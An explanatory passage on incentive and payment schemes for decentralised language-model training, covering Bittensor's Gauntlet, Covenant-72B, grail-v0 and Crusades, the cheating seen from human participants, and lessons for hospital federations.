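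*MELLODDY* (Heyndrickx et al., 2023) reports that all ten companies improved on the models they could train alone, although the gains were larger for some kinds of tests than for others. The design also partly protects against free-riders, because the shared part is of little use to a company without data to train a final part. However, a company that contributed much more than its rivals received nothing extra. This may be acceptable to ten large, identified companies bound by a contract, but an open network has to deal with participants it doesn't know.

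### Gauntlet's checks and payments

Bittensor, modelled partly on Bitcoin, is such a network. It pays participants, who can be anonymous, in its own token, TAO, for supplying and evaluating machine-learning work (*Bittensor Protocol*, 2025). An earlier training contest on the network paid only the winner. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues, 2025) reports that this encouraged participants to hoard their models instead of sharing them.

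Gauntlet, which Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, introduced, pays participants to improve a shared language model. Anyone can join. A validator, which plays the server's part in scoring, does the following:

1. It checks that updates arrive on time and in the right format, and that the participant's copy of the model is no more than about three steps out of date. Each failure cuts part of the participant's score by a quarter, so five failures in a row leave 24% of it.
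2. It applies a few participants' updates separately, five per round in the live run, and measures how much each reduces the model's error on random text. It uses the resulting ranks to update a long-term rating, like those of chess players, because the raw figures vary too much between rounds.
3. It tests whether each update helps more on text assigned to that participant than on other text. Copied updates should show no such advantage over time.
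4. It multiplies the rating by the result of the assigned-text test to get the participant's score, s.
5. It pays participants in proportion to (s − lowest score)² and combines the updates of the 15 with the highest scores, giving each equal weight.

Squaring is meant to discourage false identities. An account that scores 10 points above the minimum earns twice as much as two accounts combined that each score 5 above it. But the rule falls far short of contribution fairness. If three participants scored 7, 7 and 6 and shared a payment of 20, they would receive 10, 10 and 0, because the lowest scorer always gets nothing. In a large open group the lowest scorer is probably broken or dishonest, but honest participants with modest results still earn disproportionately little. Learn Bittensor's *τemplar*, a guide to the network's training project, warns that participants who run only the standard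 software will lose their place.

Gauntlet's participants also supply computing power rather than private data. The training text is public and the validator assigns each participant a part of it, so the validator can test whether they trained on that part. A server can't do this with hospital records it has never seen. Lidin and colleagues also assume that everyone's text is a random sample from the same collection, so no participant has unusual data like hospital C's. If C trained on its own patients, its update might rank low when tested on random cases from elsewhere, even if it were the only update that taught the model about a rare disease.

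In the first live run, participants trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters over 20,000 rounds. It did about as well as a conventionally trained model on three standard tests and learned faster in the first half of the run, which suggests that participants did more than the required minimum. In a simulation with three participants, the one that processed twice as much text received a clearly higher rating. This is evidence that pay rises with useful work, but Lidin and colleagues did not measure whether the two are proportional.

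Participants did cheat in practice. Learn Bittensor describes some who copied others' updates and some who earned a good rating and then switched off their machines. One Christmas Day, somebody disrupted the project by sending updates with enormous values, and the developers spent 48 hours fixing the problem. Gauntlet now scales every update to the same magnitude before combining them. Lidin and colleagues list two remaining risks. The scoring may miss some harmful behaviour, and a participant could send a bad update before their rating has time to fall.

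Validators need supervision too. Several of them score participants and put up deposits, but in the first version the validator with the largest deposit chose the 15 updates. *BT Consensus based Weights* studies validators who report self-serving scores, including those who copy other validators' scores, and how to penalise them.

### Gauntlet's successors in 2026

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger run, in which at least 70 participants helped to train a model with 72 billion parameters on 1.1 trillion tokens, or word pieces. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which was trained on more text. *ImportAI 449* (2026) judged that the model would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but was somewhat outdated by 2026. The payment scheme can therefore support serious training among strangers, though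 not yet at the level of the best models.

On average, 24.4 participants sent updates each round, and the validator used updates from 16.9 of them. It rejected some updates because they seemed poor or copied, but the scheme also deliberately kept more participants than it needed, as reserves. Lidin and colleagues don't report how many of those left out were honest, so the filter's error rate is unknown. Each participant also needed at least eight Nvidia B200 processors, which excluded most people before any scoring began.

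Templar Research's *grail-v0*, by the same team, comes close to separating who is admitted from how much they are paid. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own graded attempts. Participants use the current model to attempt mathematics problems. Validators check a sample of the attempts, ban cheats for about two hours, and pay the other participants by the number of valid attempts.

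The checks had to improve quickly because some participants wrote their answers with a smaller model and used the correct one only to produce the proof. Others slipped hints into the first few words of an answer. Templar Research added a test of how likely the correct model would have been to choose each word. Honest participants sometimes fail this test, so a ban requires failures in a large share of the sampled attempts. They almost never fail the original proof check, so one failure there is enough for a ban. Matching the penalty to the test's reliability would suit hospitals as well.

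Grail's payments are much less fair. They are proportional to the fourth power of the number of attempts, so splitting the work between two accounts cuts a participant's pay to an eighth, and producing twice as much brings 16 times the pay. A single processor with the standard software produced about 128 attempts per round, while the top participant produced over 7,000. Under the formula, the top participant would earn almost nine million times as much for about 55 times the work. Honest participants would also earn more by merging into one account, which could leave the network with only a few large suppliers.

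After the 72-billion-parameter run, the project replaced training with Crusades, a contest to write the most efficient training code. TAO Daily's *Covenant AI's TGIF Recap* reports that participants "broke" the first version within a day. *Why is Templar (SN3) Currently Burning 95% to 100% of Miner Emissions?*, another article on the trade site, says the winner got about 5% of the tokens set aside for participants, worth roughly $5,000 a day. The project destroyed the rest, or all of them if it detected gaming. Destroying all the tokens keeps cheats from profiting, but an honest winner can lose a day's pay because of someone else's exploit.

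Participants also depend on whoever controls the payments. In April 2026 Covenant AI, the company behind these projects, left Bittensor. Its founder, Sam Dare, accused the network's co-founder Jacob Steeves of suspending payments to Covenant's projects (The Block, *'It is decentralization theatre'*, 2026). The next day, The Block reported Steeves's reply that he has no power to suspend them (*Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit*). A hospital federation would normally settle such a dispute under its contract, which can name an arbitrator and require the operator to keep paying until the arbitrator decides.
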